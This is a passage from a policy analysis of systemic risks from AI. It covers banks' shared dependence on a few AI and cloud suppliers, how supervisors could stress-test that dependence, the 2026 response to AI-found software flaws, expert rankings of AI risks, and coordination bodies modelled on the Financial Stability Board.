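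| Whether AI makes markets move together | None available yet | Number of firms using each popular model or dataset; statistical links between AI use and price swings |
| Whether AI is adding to cyber risk | Number of AI-related attacks and internal incidents | Incidents at cloud firms and model developers |

Proxies for dependence are inexpensive to collect, and some are available quickly. A US Census Bureau survey asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI, though its coverage of the largest financial firms is uneven. But many proxies measure something other than dependence. Patent applications, for example, show which banks are developing AI. The largest American banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related applications over ten years, while a small bank that rents all its AI files none, even though it may be more exposed.

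The most serious gap in the table is the lack of direct evidence on markets, because herding was one of the main fears about AI in finance. As a substitute, the FSB points to a working paper in which Cheng, Lin and Zhao found links between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume, price variance and the gap between buying and selling prices. An outage is a little like an experiment, since it removes the tool from many traders at once. But something else could explain the links, because a busy news day could both move markets and overload ChatGPT.

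### The suppliers behind the supplier

The same report divides the supply chain for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, models, and the applications that staff use. The market for specialised chips is the most concentrated. Several large technology companies also work in more than one layer, so a bank that buys its model from one firm and its cloud service from another may still depend on the same company in more than one layer.

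The FSB judges whether a dependence threatens the system by asking how critical the service is, how concentrated its supply is, and how easily users could replace it. The answers have to be considered together, because a chatbot that drafts internal memos could fail at every bank on the same day without much harm, and a critical service is less worrying if banks can replace it within an hour.

Authorities know most about whether firms buy AI from outside suppliers and least about whether those firms could switch suppliers. The FSB found little evidence that any authority was evaluating in depth whether AI services could be replaced. When authorities ask which services are critical, they mostly rely on each bank's own judgement, and a bank naturally considers the effect on itself. A service whose loss would be a minor inconvenience to each bank could still matter if all of them lost it at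 once.

Some gaps in the data come from differing definitions. When banks adjust an outside model, some report it as an outside model and others as their own. Banks can also download some models without signing a contract with the developer, so a register of contracts will miss those models. Fewer than half of the authorities that responded collected data every year, and none collected it more often. Most surveys also leave out the AI providers, which financial supervisors generally have no power to question.

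The best public figures come from a 2024 survey by two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Outside suppliers provided 33% of AI uses in British finance, up from 17% in 2022. The three most-named model providers accounted for 44% of all mentions, up from 18%. The top three cloud firms had about three-quarters of the cloud market. If mentions are treated as market shares, the index for models would be between roughly 650 and 1,900. For cloud services, it would be between about 1,900 and 5,600. The invented figure of 3,800 is plausible for cloud services but was too high for models in 2024.

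Firms rated only 16% of the AI uses supplied by outside companies as highly important to their business. That was reassuring at the time, but the figure is not a reliable guide to 2026, because a firm can move a tool from drafting memos to approving loans within two years.

### What 2026 added

Central banks have become more worried since then, though their published measurements have not improved as much. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, lists heavy reliance on a few suppliers among the factors that amplify operational risk. A longer study in the same edition, Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, finds that firms can share a risk even when they use the same technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example,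 if one bank's fraud detection and another's credit scoring relied on the same model, both would stop if that model stopped working.

The study also notes that a bank can be exposed through its borrowers as well as its own software, if their businesses rely on AI or are losing customers to it. The ECB calls for better data and stronger oversight of critical providers. It also warns, much as the FSB did a year earlier, that existing surveys are hard to compare because their definitions and questions differ.

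Simulations suggest that firms sharing an AI model may not behave alike. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of AI in situations where a bank run could start. Programs that learned by trial and error coordinated closely but were prone to runs. Large language models were less prone to runs but behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. If real markets work like this, counting the firms that use one language model could overstate the risk of herding. The count would still be the right measure of exposure to an outage, which stops every user regardless of how they behave.

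### From a map to a decision

A supervisor who wanted to act on the three-provider example would start by asking every bank to report, for each important service, which model it uses, which cloud service that model runs on, what the bank would do without it, and how long a replacement would take. The FSB suggests keeping surveys to a few valuable questions, and one authority credited simple questions for its very high response rate. The supervisor could then combine the answers into a map of shared dependence, which no bank can do for itself.

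The map makes a system-wide stress test possible. In an ordinary stress test, a bank estimates whether it would survive a given shock. A system-wide test also covers how the banks' responses would affect one another. The ECB ran an exercise of this kind in May 2026 for private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and similar lenders make to companies. It began with direct losses, added losses on loans to software firms, and then modelled a fall in prices across wider markets. Insurance Journal's *Private Credit Losses May Hit Insurers More Than Banks, ECB Says* (2026) reports that insurers suffered the largest losses in absolute terms, which a test confined to banks would have missed.

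An AI version of the test could remove the largest provider for five days. Suppose every bank that uses it has an exit plan, which sets out how the bank would leave a supplier, and every plan names the smallest provider as the replacement. That provider would have to serve 70% of banks instead of 20%, three and a half times its normal load. Each plan looks fine on its own, but together they would probably cause a second failure. Even if the banks divided themselves between the two remaining providers in proportion to their size, each provider would have to handle double its normal load overnight. The result would give the supervisor reason to make banks vary their plans, or to ask providers how much spare capacity they have.

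The practices now under discussion stop short of this. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft issued for comment in June, would have firms include AI scenarios in their own tests and manage the risk of relying on a few suppliers. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* notes that the FSB does not intend it as an international standard. Tests by individual firms are useful, but they continue the practice of checking banks one at a time. In August the FSB chair called for preparation against simultaneous failures, as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, and tests by individual firms are poorly suited to that.

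Some exit plans rely on staff instead of another supplier. The staff must still be able to do the work, and this ability may fade quickly, as it did for the clinicians who became worse at finding tumours without software. A bank that plans to return to manual loan approval should occasionally have staff approve loans manually to keep them in practice.

Regulators can also designate a supplier as critical and supervise it directly. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* describes a British regime that gives regulators direct oversight of suppliers whose failure could affect several financial firms, while the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets requirements for technology suppliers' risks. Designation closes part of the gap in supervisors' powers, but it depends on a good map of which firms rely on which suppliers. Without one, regulators will tend to pick the famous cloud companies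 and overlook a small firm whose fraud-detection software runs at every bank. Customers may also treat designation as an official endorsement, which would increase dependence on the designated suppliers.

Breaking up the supply is harder than any of this, because frontier models cost so much to develop that the market tends towards a few providers. A rule that forced banks to use many small providers could also leave them with worse models. Supervisors will probably achieve more by making it easier to switch, for example by encouraging banks to keep on their own computers an open-weight model, which its developer has published for others to run.

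### Whether system-wide supervision works in finance

Most of the evidence concerns housing, where authorities have used macroprudential tools to restrain borrowing. The broadest review, *Effects of Macroprudential Policy* (Araujo and colleagues, 2020), gathered more than 6,000 estimates and found that the tools reduced credit, with weaker and less certain effects on house prices. It also found leakage, in which some lending moved to places the rules did not cover. The same could happen with AI rules if banks stopped buying a popular model directly but kept using it through other firms' software.

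Later reviews give smaller effects, because researchers are more likely to publish results that show a policy working. *Borrower-Based Macroprudential Measures and Credit Growth* (Malovaná, Hodula and colleagues, 2022) found that limits on household borrowing reduced annual credit growth by 1.6 percentage points on average in the published estimates. Malovaná, Hodula and Gric (2024) put the reduction at 0.6 to 1.1 points after correcting for publication bias in a more comparable set of studies.

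Fell reviewed 81 studies of many different tools and found an even smaller average effect. Tightening a measure reduced housing credit growth by 0.037 standard deviations over a year, and house price growth by 0.022. In a country where credit growth had a standard deviation of five percentage points, the first figure would be less than 0.2 points. Limits on loan repayments relative to income had a much larger effect when studied alone, at about 0.37 standard deviations, or nearly two points in the same country.

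Even the small average effect may be too high. Fell's main figure comes from a method that many meta-analysts use only after a simpler test has shown an effect clearly different from zero. Here the simpler test showed almost exactly zero effect on credit and no clear effect on house prices. Fell may be right that publication bias distorts that result, but a stricter reader would conclude that a few well-targeted tools have a proven effect on borrowing and the average tool does not.

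However, extra capital is also meant to help banks survive a bust, not only to slow credit. Fell cites better-designed studies which found that banks with more spare capital kept up their lending better during the pandemic. This is the most relevant finding for AI, where a working backup is the equivalent of spare capital. The rest of the evidence has little bearing on AI because it tests rules that restrict lending, and a supervisor who only maps dependence on AI systems does not restrict their use.

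### What happened after the ESRB's warnings

The ESRB's record is a closer test of what monitoring can do without the power to give orders. Governments must act on its non-binding recommendations or explain why they have not. Dierick reports a very high rate of compliance and credits this procedure, the board's membership and the threat of publication.

HOFINET's *European Systemic Risk Board Issues Eight Warnings* lists the eight countries that the board warned in 2016 about risks in their housing markets, including Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. In 2019 the board sent specific recommendations to Belgium, Finland and those four countries. In 2022 it still judged housing risks high in all four, according to the blog Unassuming Economist (2022).

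The board's own review of the six countries, the ESRB's *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2023), nevertheless rated three fully compliant, two largely compliant and one partially compliant. It found that governments had acted on 13 of 18 detailed recommendations, but that vulnerabilities remained elevated in all six countries. Sweden was rated fully compliant, yet a few months later the ESRB (2024) judged Swedish policy appropriate but only partially sufficient.

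Both verdicts can be true, because the compliance grades for structural reforms measured whether a country was moving in the right direction, not whether it had done enough. The board also warns the countries with the worst problems, so continued risk doesn't prove that its warnings failed. Prices and debts might have risen further without the warnings. The record does show that governments will often respond to a published warning they could legally ignore, but that their response may fall well short of what the risk requires. An AI body with similar powers should publish the dependence figures beside the compliance grades, so that readers can see whether dependence remains high despite good grades.

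### Sectors without a supervisor

All of this assumes a supervisor that can require answers. A central bank can question every bank in the country about its suppliers, but most sectors that use AI have no equivalent. Health regulators inspect hospitals and approve medical devices, but they rarely have a list of which hospitals rely on which general-purpose model. Schools, law firms and small manufacturers are even less likely to have a supervisor that could collect this information.

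Copying financial supervision into each sector would take years and a lot of money. It may be easier to ask the suppliers, since ten suppliers can answer at less cost than ten thousand hospitals. A few model developers and cloud firms could report roughly how many organisations in each sector use their services, and how many could not operate for a day without them. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents from model providers, but those powers are meant for checking compliance with the AI Act and may not cover customer figures.

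Suppliers would still provide only part of the information needed. A developer that sells its model through a software company may not know that a hospital uses it, and cannot judge what the hospital would do during an outage. Public buyers can collect some of the missing information. A national health service could require every software vendor, as a condition of sale, to disclose which models its product uses and who supplies them.

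## Getting a diffuse risk onto decision-makers' agendas

A supervisor who has mapped which banks share an AI model still has to get someone to act on the findings. Ministers and legislators can deal with only a few subjects at a time, and a risk spread thinly over thousands of organisations tends to get less attention than one in the news. Political scientists have studied for decades, mostly in the United States, how subjects get officials' attention. Their work suggests some practical steps. The response to AI-found software flaws in 2026 shows that a risk can reach the agenda quickly and still lead to little action.

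### Why evidence alone seldom moves policy

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on about 250 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy, describes three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups. Policy tends to change when someone joins all three during a brief opportunity, which Kingdon called a policy window. A new technical report mostly affects the problem stream, so even excellent evidence may change nothing if nobody has a workable proposal or the government has promised voters the opposite of what it supports.

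In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policies stay much the same for decades and then change quickly. They argue that a small group of officials and specialists usually controls a subject while everyone else attends to other things. The group loses control when outsiders begin to see the subject differently and take it to a new venue, such as a court or another legislative committee. Nuclear power is one of their main cases. American utilities placed their last reactor orders of that era in 1978, after years of growing opposition. The change was therefore well under way before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which often gets the credit for it.

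A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or scare that draws political attention to a problem, and that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. Its effect depends heavily on who is prepared for it. Thomas Birkland compared several kinds of focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997) and found that earthquakes tended to produce discussion of better building and planning, because scientists and engineers had organised around the subject and had proposals ready. No comparable group had organised around hurricanes, and debate was mostly about relief for the victims.

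These theories explain change better than they predict it. Almost any reform can look as if three streams met, and nobody can reliably recognise a policy window until it has opened. The theories are still useful to someone trying to get a diffuse risk onto the agenda, because they identify what is usually missing.

### AI-found software flaws, April to August 2026

In April 2026, AI developers reported that their newest models could find serious flaws in widely used software. The best known was Anthropic's Mythos, and large banks were among its first users. Such models can help defenders repair their systems, but they can also help attackers. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that attackers can now build a working attack on a newly discovered flaw within minutes. In March, the security firm Mandiant found that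 patches lagged behind attacks by an average of seven days.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Known connection to earlier events |
|---|---|---|
| April | Developers report what their models can find | |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Probable; the order names no model |
| Early June | The FSB discusses the new models at its plenary meeting | Direct; its statement mentions their unveiling |
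| 1 July | The UN's scientific panel publishes its first report | None needed; the panel was due to report |
| 14 July | The White House launches the clearinghouse, "Gold Eagle" | Direct; the June order required it |
| 31 August | The FSB publishes its chair's letter to the G20 | The FSB had held the concern since June |

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with companies that volunteered. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which were real and help distribute patches. The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a scheme under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order ruled out using this scheme to create compulsory licensing.

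The April findings probably prompted the order, but this has not been proven. Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Paul Hastings, write in *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* only that the effort "seems to be" a direct response to powerful new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as the latest in a series on AI and cybersecurity, so the White House might have issued something similar anyway.

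The UN panel's report cannot have influenced an order signed a month earlier. The Financial Stability Board (2026) had also raised the subject before the report, saying after its plenary in early June that frontier models might sharply increase cyber risks and that rushed patching could add to the problems. The panel may have lent the August letter some support, but the order of events isn't enough to establish that. Martin points to incidents closer in time, which occurred during security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. Here, a demonstration of what models could do reached governments well before the formal assessment did.

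### What the attention produced

The clearinghouse opened 12 days late, a short delay for a government programme. It is housed in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House (2026) said at the launch that the clearinghouse was already taking in reports of flaws and deciding which to handle first.

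The clearinghouse cannot make a company fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

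A month after the launch, security specialists disagreed about whether the clearinghouse was worth having. Alex Stamos, a security executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that industry was already doing the work and that Congress had given the government's part of it to another agency, CISA, which the administration had since cut back. Katie Moussouris, an expert on disclosing flaws, saw value in removing duplicate reports and sending fixes to everyone affected. But she warned that the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that receives the reports had too few analysts, and that a single store of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. Most researchers will also keep reporting flaws directly to the software's maintainers, so the clearinghouse will see only a fraction of them.

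The measures aimed at the models themselves were mostly voluntary too. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) observes that the order doesn't directly mention testing and gives no purpose for the 30-day access beyond deciding whether a model is covered. But the government used compulsion at least once, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

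At the international level, there was little beyond a warning from Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England. His letter was dated 28 August, shortly before the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville, North Carolina. It called cyber risk from frontier AI the most immediate concern. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* notes that his previous two letters had concentrated on other subjects, including the Middle East conflict and private credit. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes his statement that such risks "will not respect national borders". Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026) reports that he also warned that G20 countries lack systems to manage the deployment of advanced models.

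Bailey asked governments to prioritize supporting the safe release of models, and asked financial firms to make sure they could recover from attacks. Neither request was binding. The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) said the board was considering what steps it could take within its mandate.

The subject has at least stayed on the agenda. On 1 December, American bank regulators defended their cyber practices before a House committee after a breach of a Treasury system (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). But continued attention doesn't show that anyone is safer. In August, Moussouris had urged the government to record a baseline, since without one nobody would know whether the clearinghouse had helped.

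Kingdon's account fits this case well. The problem was easy to demonstrate, the idea of coordinating reports of flaws was decades old, and a voluntary scheme suited an administration that opposes licensing. Decision-makers took up the issue without waiting for a disaster. But these advantages made the case unusually easy. The loss of clinical skill has no dramatic demonstration, no established system for handling it and no industry asking for help.

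### Ranking the risks

Officials who accept that AI poses many risks will still ask which to address first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to answer this. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round.

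Each expert rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards, and again assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective measures.

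| Five highest-rated risks | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

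The order within the top five means very little, because their average scores differ by only 0.05 points. The ranking also depends on what officials care about most. Competition between developers ties for first if they rank risks by how much practical measures would cut the chance of catastrophe, which is about ten percentage points in its case. If they rank by the chance that remains after those measures, environmental harm, which isn't in the table, joins the leaders at 12%.

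Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates as if the risks were independent, since they did not ask about the combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. Doing so with exactly a 10% chance for each of the 18 would put the probability of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. "Catastrophe" also covers losses of very different sizes. A loss of $100 billion qualifies but is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, so an expert could expect a catastrophe of that size without expecting anything like the end of civilisation.

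The participants were specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, and those who volunteered may be more worried than their colleagues. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The study is a good record of what worries people who work on AI risk, but its exact percentages are weakly supported.

It also did not cover which safeguards would work or what they would cost. A government deciding where to focus its effort needs that information as much as the ranking.

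### What different groups put first

A ranking also depends on who makes it. About 79% of the Delphi experts came from Europe or North America. The United Nations reached a different mix of people when it prepared for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues report that six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, institutions and access to technology) first. Most other groups put safety first.

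Capacity-building and safety overlap, so governments that chose capacity-building don't necessarily care less about safety. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A ministry with no one who can interpret a safety test has good reason to ask for staff before tests. But capacity-building also covers computing power and economic development, so not every government that chose it was asking for better oversight. Anyone who brings a safety proposal to a UN meeting would probably do well to include training and funds for the countries that must carry it out.

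Rankings also depend on which risks the experts are offered. Saeri and colleagues' list of 24 risks included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits only as part of the concentration of power. It didn't include a lack of government expertise as a separate risk, so their experts could not have ranked that first.

### An owner, a measure and a forum

Once a risk is ranked, somebody has to be responsible for it. The Delphi experts assigned the most responsibility for nearly every risk to developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, typically rating them 4 or 5 out of 5. They judged users and the affected public most vulnerable, but rated their responsibility only 2 or 3. They considered companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable and also assigned them comparatively little responsibility, which is a little surprising given how many users one cloud failure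 can affect.

Such categories are too broad to act on. "Governance bodies" includes governments, regulators and standards organisations, and each can reasonably assume that another will go first. Saeri and colleagues similarly warn that when many actors share a responsibility, none of them may take it on. An agenda item should therefore name one office that must report back, even if a dozen others have to help. The June order did this by putting the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse. Specialists criticised the choice because the Treasury has little experience of coordinating software repairs, but Congress does know which department to question.

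The item should also come with a measure that the owner could adopt soon. The Brazilian mayors who heard about research on tax reminder letters could send such letters themselves, and many did. A health minister asked to "address overreliance on AI" has no comparable step to take.

A group of doctors that wants action on the loss of clinical skill could ask the national hospital regulator to have each hospital test a sample of its clinicians every year on scans without AI support, and to publish the average scores. The test would cost little, require no one to give up the software, and produce evidence that officials now lack. If the scores did not fall, the regulator could drop the test.

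The group should then choose a forum whose recommendations require a response. In Britain, for example, the government normally replies to a parliamentary select committee's report within two months. If a committee recommended the test, the government would reply in writing and would have to give reasons for refusing. No state has to answer a proposal made at the UN's Global Dialogue. Budgets and expiring laws offer other opportunities, and everyone knows their dates in advance. The next budget will be better evidence of the government's commitment to Gold Eagle than another launch would be.

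### How slow risks lose their place

Decision-makers can pass over even a well-prepared proposal in favor of a more dramatic subject. Overreliance on AI came eighth when the Delphi experts chose their three greatest concerns, but twentieth when those who knew about the risk rated its severity. Part of the gap may come from the severity scale. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that its thresholds may be easier to imagine for a security failure than for gradual social change. A million deaths from a weapon is easy to picture, but a profession's slow loss of skill may never produce a comparable number. Putting gradual risks on a separate list, with its own measures of harm, would avoid rating them on a scale that suits sudden ones.

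Advocates can also link a slow risk to a sudden one. In his letter, Bailey included a call to prepare for simultaneous failures in a warning about cyberattacks. Supervisors had worried about shared dependence for years, and cyberattacks gave them a reason to raise it with finance ministers. The drawback is that measures designed against attackers may do little about a supplier that goes out of business.

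Having more forums gives an advocate more chances to find a sympathetic audience, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect, but it also lets governments endorse a concern in several places without acting on it in any of them. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, governments could discuss AI at the G7 summit in France, the UN dialogue, two other UN gatherings in Geneva, and China's World AI Conference. Tanner and colleagues add that 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a new Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation, while the United States and 34 others signed a separate joint statement. Even the software-flaw case has this problem, with at least three industry projects now coordinating repairs alongside Gold Eagle.

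Subjects can also drop off the agenda between meetings. In May the G7 updated the reporting framework of its Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers describe how they manage risks. In June the G7 leaders adopted a declaration on child safety online, but their texts did not mention the process. The omission doesn't end the reporting scheme, but it makes it easier for developers to give it low priority. The UN dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027. Anyone who raises a slow risk there should arrange beforehand for a permanent body to take it over.

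### What focusing events leave behind

Some of the most durable safety institutions began with a sudden event, so such events are not only distractions. NASA's reporting system for pilots followed the crash of TWA Flight 514, and the G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) after the 2008 financial crisis. Much of the work at both now concerns problems that develop gradually.

The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had already argued about oil-spill legislation for well over a decade, and in August 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, one of the changes Birkland studied. The law phased in double hulls for tankers over 25 years. It also activated a fund for cleaning up spills, which Congress had created in 1986 without authorising its use. The accident supplied the political pressure, but much of the policy already existed. Preparing treaty texts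 or a modest national measure before a crisis follows the same logic.

Like the crises that led to treaties, these examples are not a fair sample, because many other events produce only a few hearings and an emergency payment. The institutions that lasted also had staff, money and a defined job, which Gold Eagle has only in part. An executive order is easy to reverse. President Biden signed a broad order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Legislation gives better protection but no guarantee, as Stamos's complaint about the cuts to CISA suggests. Congress could help the clearinghouse outlast the scare that produced it by giving it its own budget and requiring it to publish each year how many flaws it received, how many its partners fixed and how long the repairs took.

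## Setting up a body that coordinates without commanding

When a model that banks, hospitals and ministries all use begins to fail, dozens of offices are each responsible for part of the response, and none of them can give the others orders. A coordination body brings these offices together, shares information among them and aligns their work, but cannot command them. Governments and companies have set up at least six such bodies for AI since 2023. Finance has a much older one, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), and its record gives a fair idea of what to expect.

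### Steering through intermediaries

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal call this way of governing orchestration. *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015), which they edited with Philipp Genschel and Bernhard Zangl, describes how a body with little power over the people it wants to influence enlists intermediaries who have more. It can't command the intermediaries either, so it offers them things they want, such as a meeting place, information, money or official approval. In delegation, by contrast, a body gives an agent authority and can take it back.

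The FSB orchestrated the disclosure of climate risks. In 2015 the G20 asked it how finance should take account of climate change, and it set up a task force of people from banks, insurers and other large companies. The task force had no authority over anyone, but in 2017 it published 11 recommended disclosures. Investors began asking companies for them, and several governments, including Britain's, later made them compulsory. In its last status report, the task force found that 58% of the companies it reviewed made at least five of the 11 disclosures for 2022, up from 18% for 2020, but only 4% made all of them. Such widespread but partial disclosure is a decent result for an aggregate-effort problem, though it would be close to useless for a weakest-link problem.

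Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion among AI policy specialists in which one speaker said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, as a conductor does an orchestra. That could work, but only if some of those institutions have powers of their own.

### How the Financial Stability Board works

The G7 created the FSB's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis. It had few members and a weak mandate, and it did not prevent the 2008 crisis. The G20's leaders replaced it with the FSB in April 2009. Anyone founding a similar body for AI would face the same choices they did.

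Membership probably matters most. The FSB's members are finance ministries, central banks and market regulators from the EU and 24 countries and territories, along with the IMF, the World Bank and the committees that write international rules for banks, insurers and securities markets. Dozens of other countries take part only through regional groups, which keeps the main meetings small but makes the FSB somewhat less legitimate. The kind of official who attends matters even more than the number, because a bank supervisor who agrees to something in Basel often has the authority to carry it out at home.

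The FSB's mandate is to find weaknesses in the financial system and coordinate the authorities and rule-writers who can fix them. It leaves most detailed rules to the specialist committees. Its charter is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations", which helps explain how governments could agree on it within months. Members still commit, chiefly to apply international standards and to let the IMF, the World Bank and one another review their progress.

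The FSB's secretariat is a few dozen people in Basel, many of them on loan from members. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, houses and funds the secretariat. The members decide by consensus, so a reluctant member can block or weaken a text. The FSB has no legal right to a bank's data, but its members have that right in their own countries, and they can pool what their secrecy laws allow.

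The FSB also reports to the G20, whose leaders can't order a parliament to pass a reform but can publicly promise one. A finance minister who is late then has to explain the delay. Peer reviews provide evidence of whether members have carried out reforms. In a country review, officials from other members examine what a government has done since the IMF and World Bank last assessed its financial system. They question the government, discuss their draft report with the other members and publish the final version. A thematic review compares all members on a single reform.

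### How far its members carried out the reforms

Members did much of what they promised after 2008, though often late. The G20 wanted new rules for privately traded derivatives by the end of 2012. FSB progress reports from around 2021 show that 23 of 24 jurisdictions required firms to report these trades, but only 13 had comprehensive rules for moving standard contracts onto exchanges or electronic platforms. Banks also became much safer, with core capital at large international banks rising from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13% a decade later, according to the Basel Committee, which writes the international capital rules.

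Progress slowed as the crisis receded. Regulators agreed on the last part of the bank capital rules in 2017 and, after a pandemic delay, set it to take effect in January 2023. The United States had still not put it into force at the start of 2026. In October 2025, an FSB peer review found significant gaps and inconsistencies in how members had applied the FSB's recommendations on crypto-assets.

It's hard to say how much of this the FSB caused. Regulators who had just rescued their banks wanted them to hold more capital anyway, and the FSB may have helped mainly by assuring each regulator that the others would act too. Reviews can identify countries that fall behind, but they are less effective at getting them to change. In 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", and the EU kept some of the exceptions that had led to the grade. We should expect an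 AI body founded without a crisis to achieve less than the FSB did in its first ten years.

### The AI bodies on the same choices

| | Members | Mandate | Secretariat | Decisions | Right to information | Link to other bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB, for comparison | Ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the EU | Find weaknesses and coordinate reform | A few dozen staff in Basel | Consensus | None itself; members have legal powers at home | Reports to the G20 |
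| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Shared methods for testing AI | UK coordinates | Agreement among members | None itself; most institutes rely on developers' consent | Writes guidance for outside testers |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Safety research and sharing of threats | Own staff; members pay | Member companies | Whatever members agree to share | No formal tie to a regulator |
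| EU AI Office and Board | 27 states on the Board; the Office is part of the Commission | Apply the AI Act | The Office serves the Board | The Board advises; the Commission enforces rules on general-purpose models | Documents and access to models | Links national authorities |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Discussion | UN staff | Co-chairs summarise; governments consult | None | Hears the UN scientific panel |
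| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding countries | Cooperation, mostly with developing countries | Seat in Shanghai | Treaty body, still starting up | None announced | Commits itself to the purposes of the UN Charter |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Four federal officials | Coordinate federal work on AI | Director of national intelligence leads | Reports to the president and chief of staff | None announced | Consults companies and public groups |

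The network of AI safety institutes looks most like the FSB. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops "safety" and describes the work fairly well.

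That work includes three published joint tests. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran one model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three standard benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports that they met weekly, used two testing platforms and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the answers. Without this coordination, two institutes can get different scores from the same model and not know why. The second test covered several languages. The third tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States.

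An institute can take part in a joint test without being able to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of all three exercises and found that the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third test, and Canada analysed Cantonese and Farsi, but there is no record of either running a model itself. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenyan staff were well placed to spot mistakes in Kiswahili that came from a tool they didn't control. Adan and colleagues can't tell from the documents whether Kenya and Canada chose this division of labour. They recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and letting each lead at least one part of the test, which is sensible either way.

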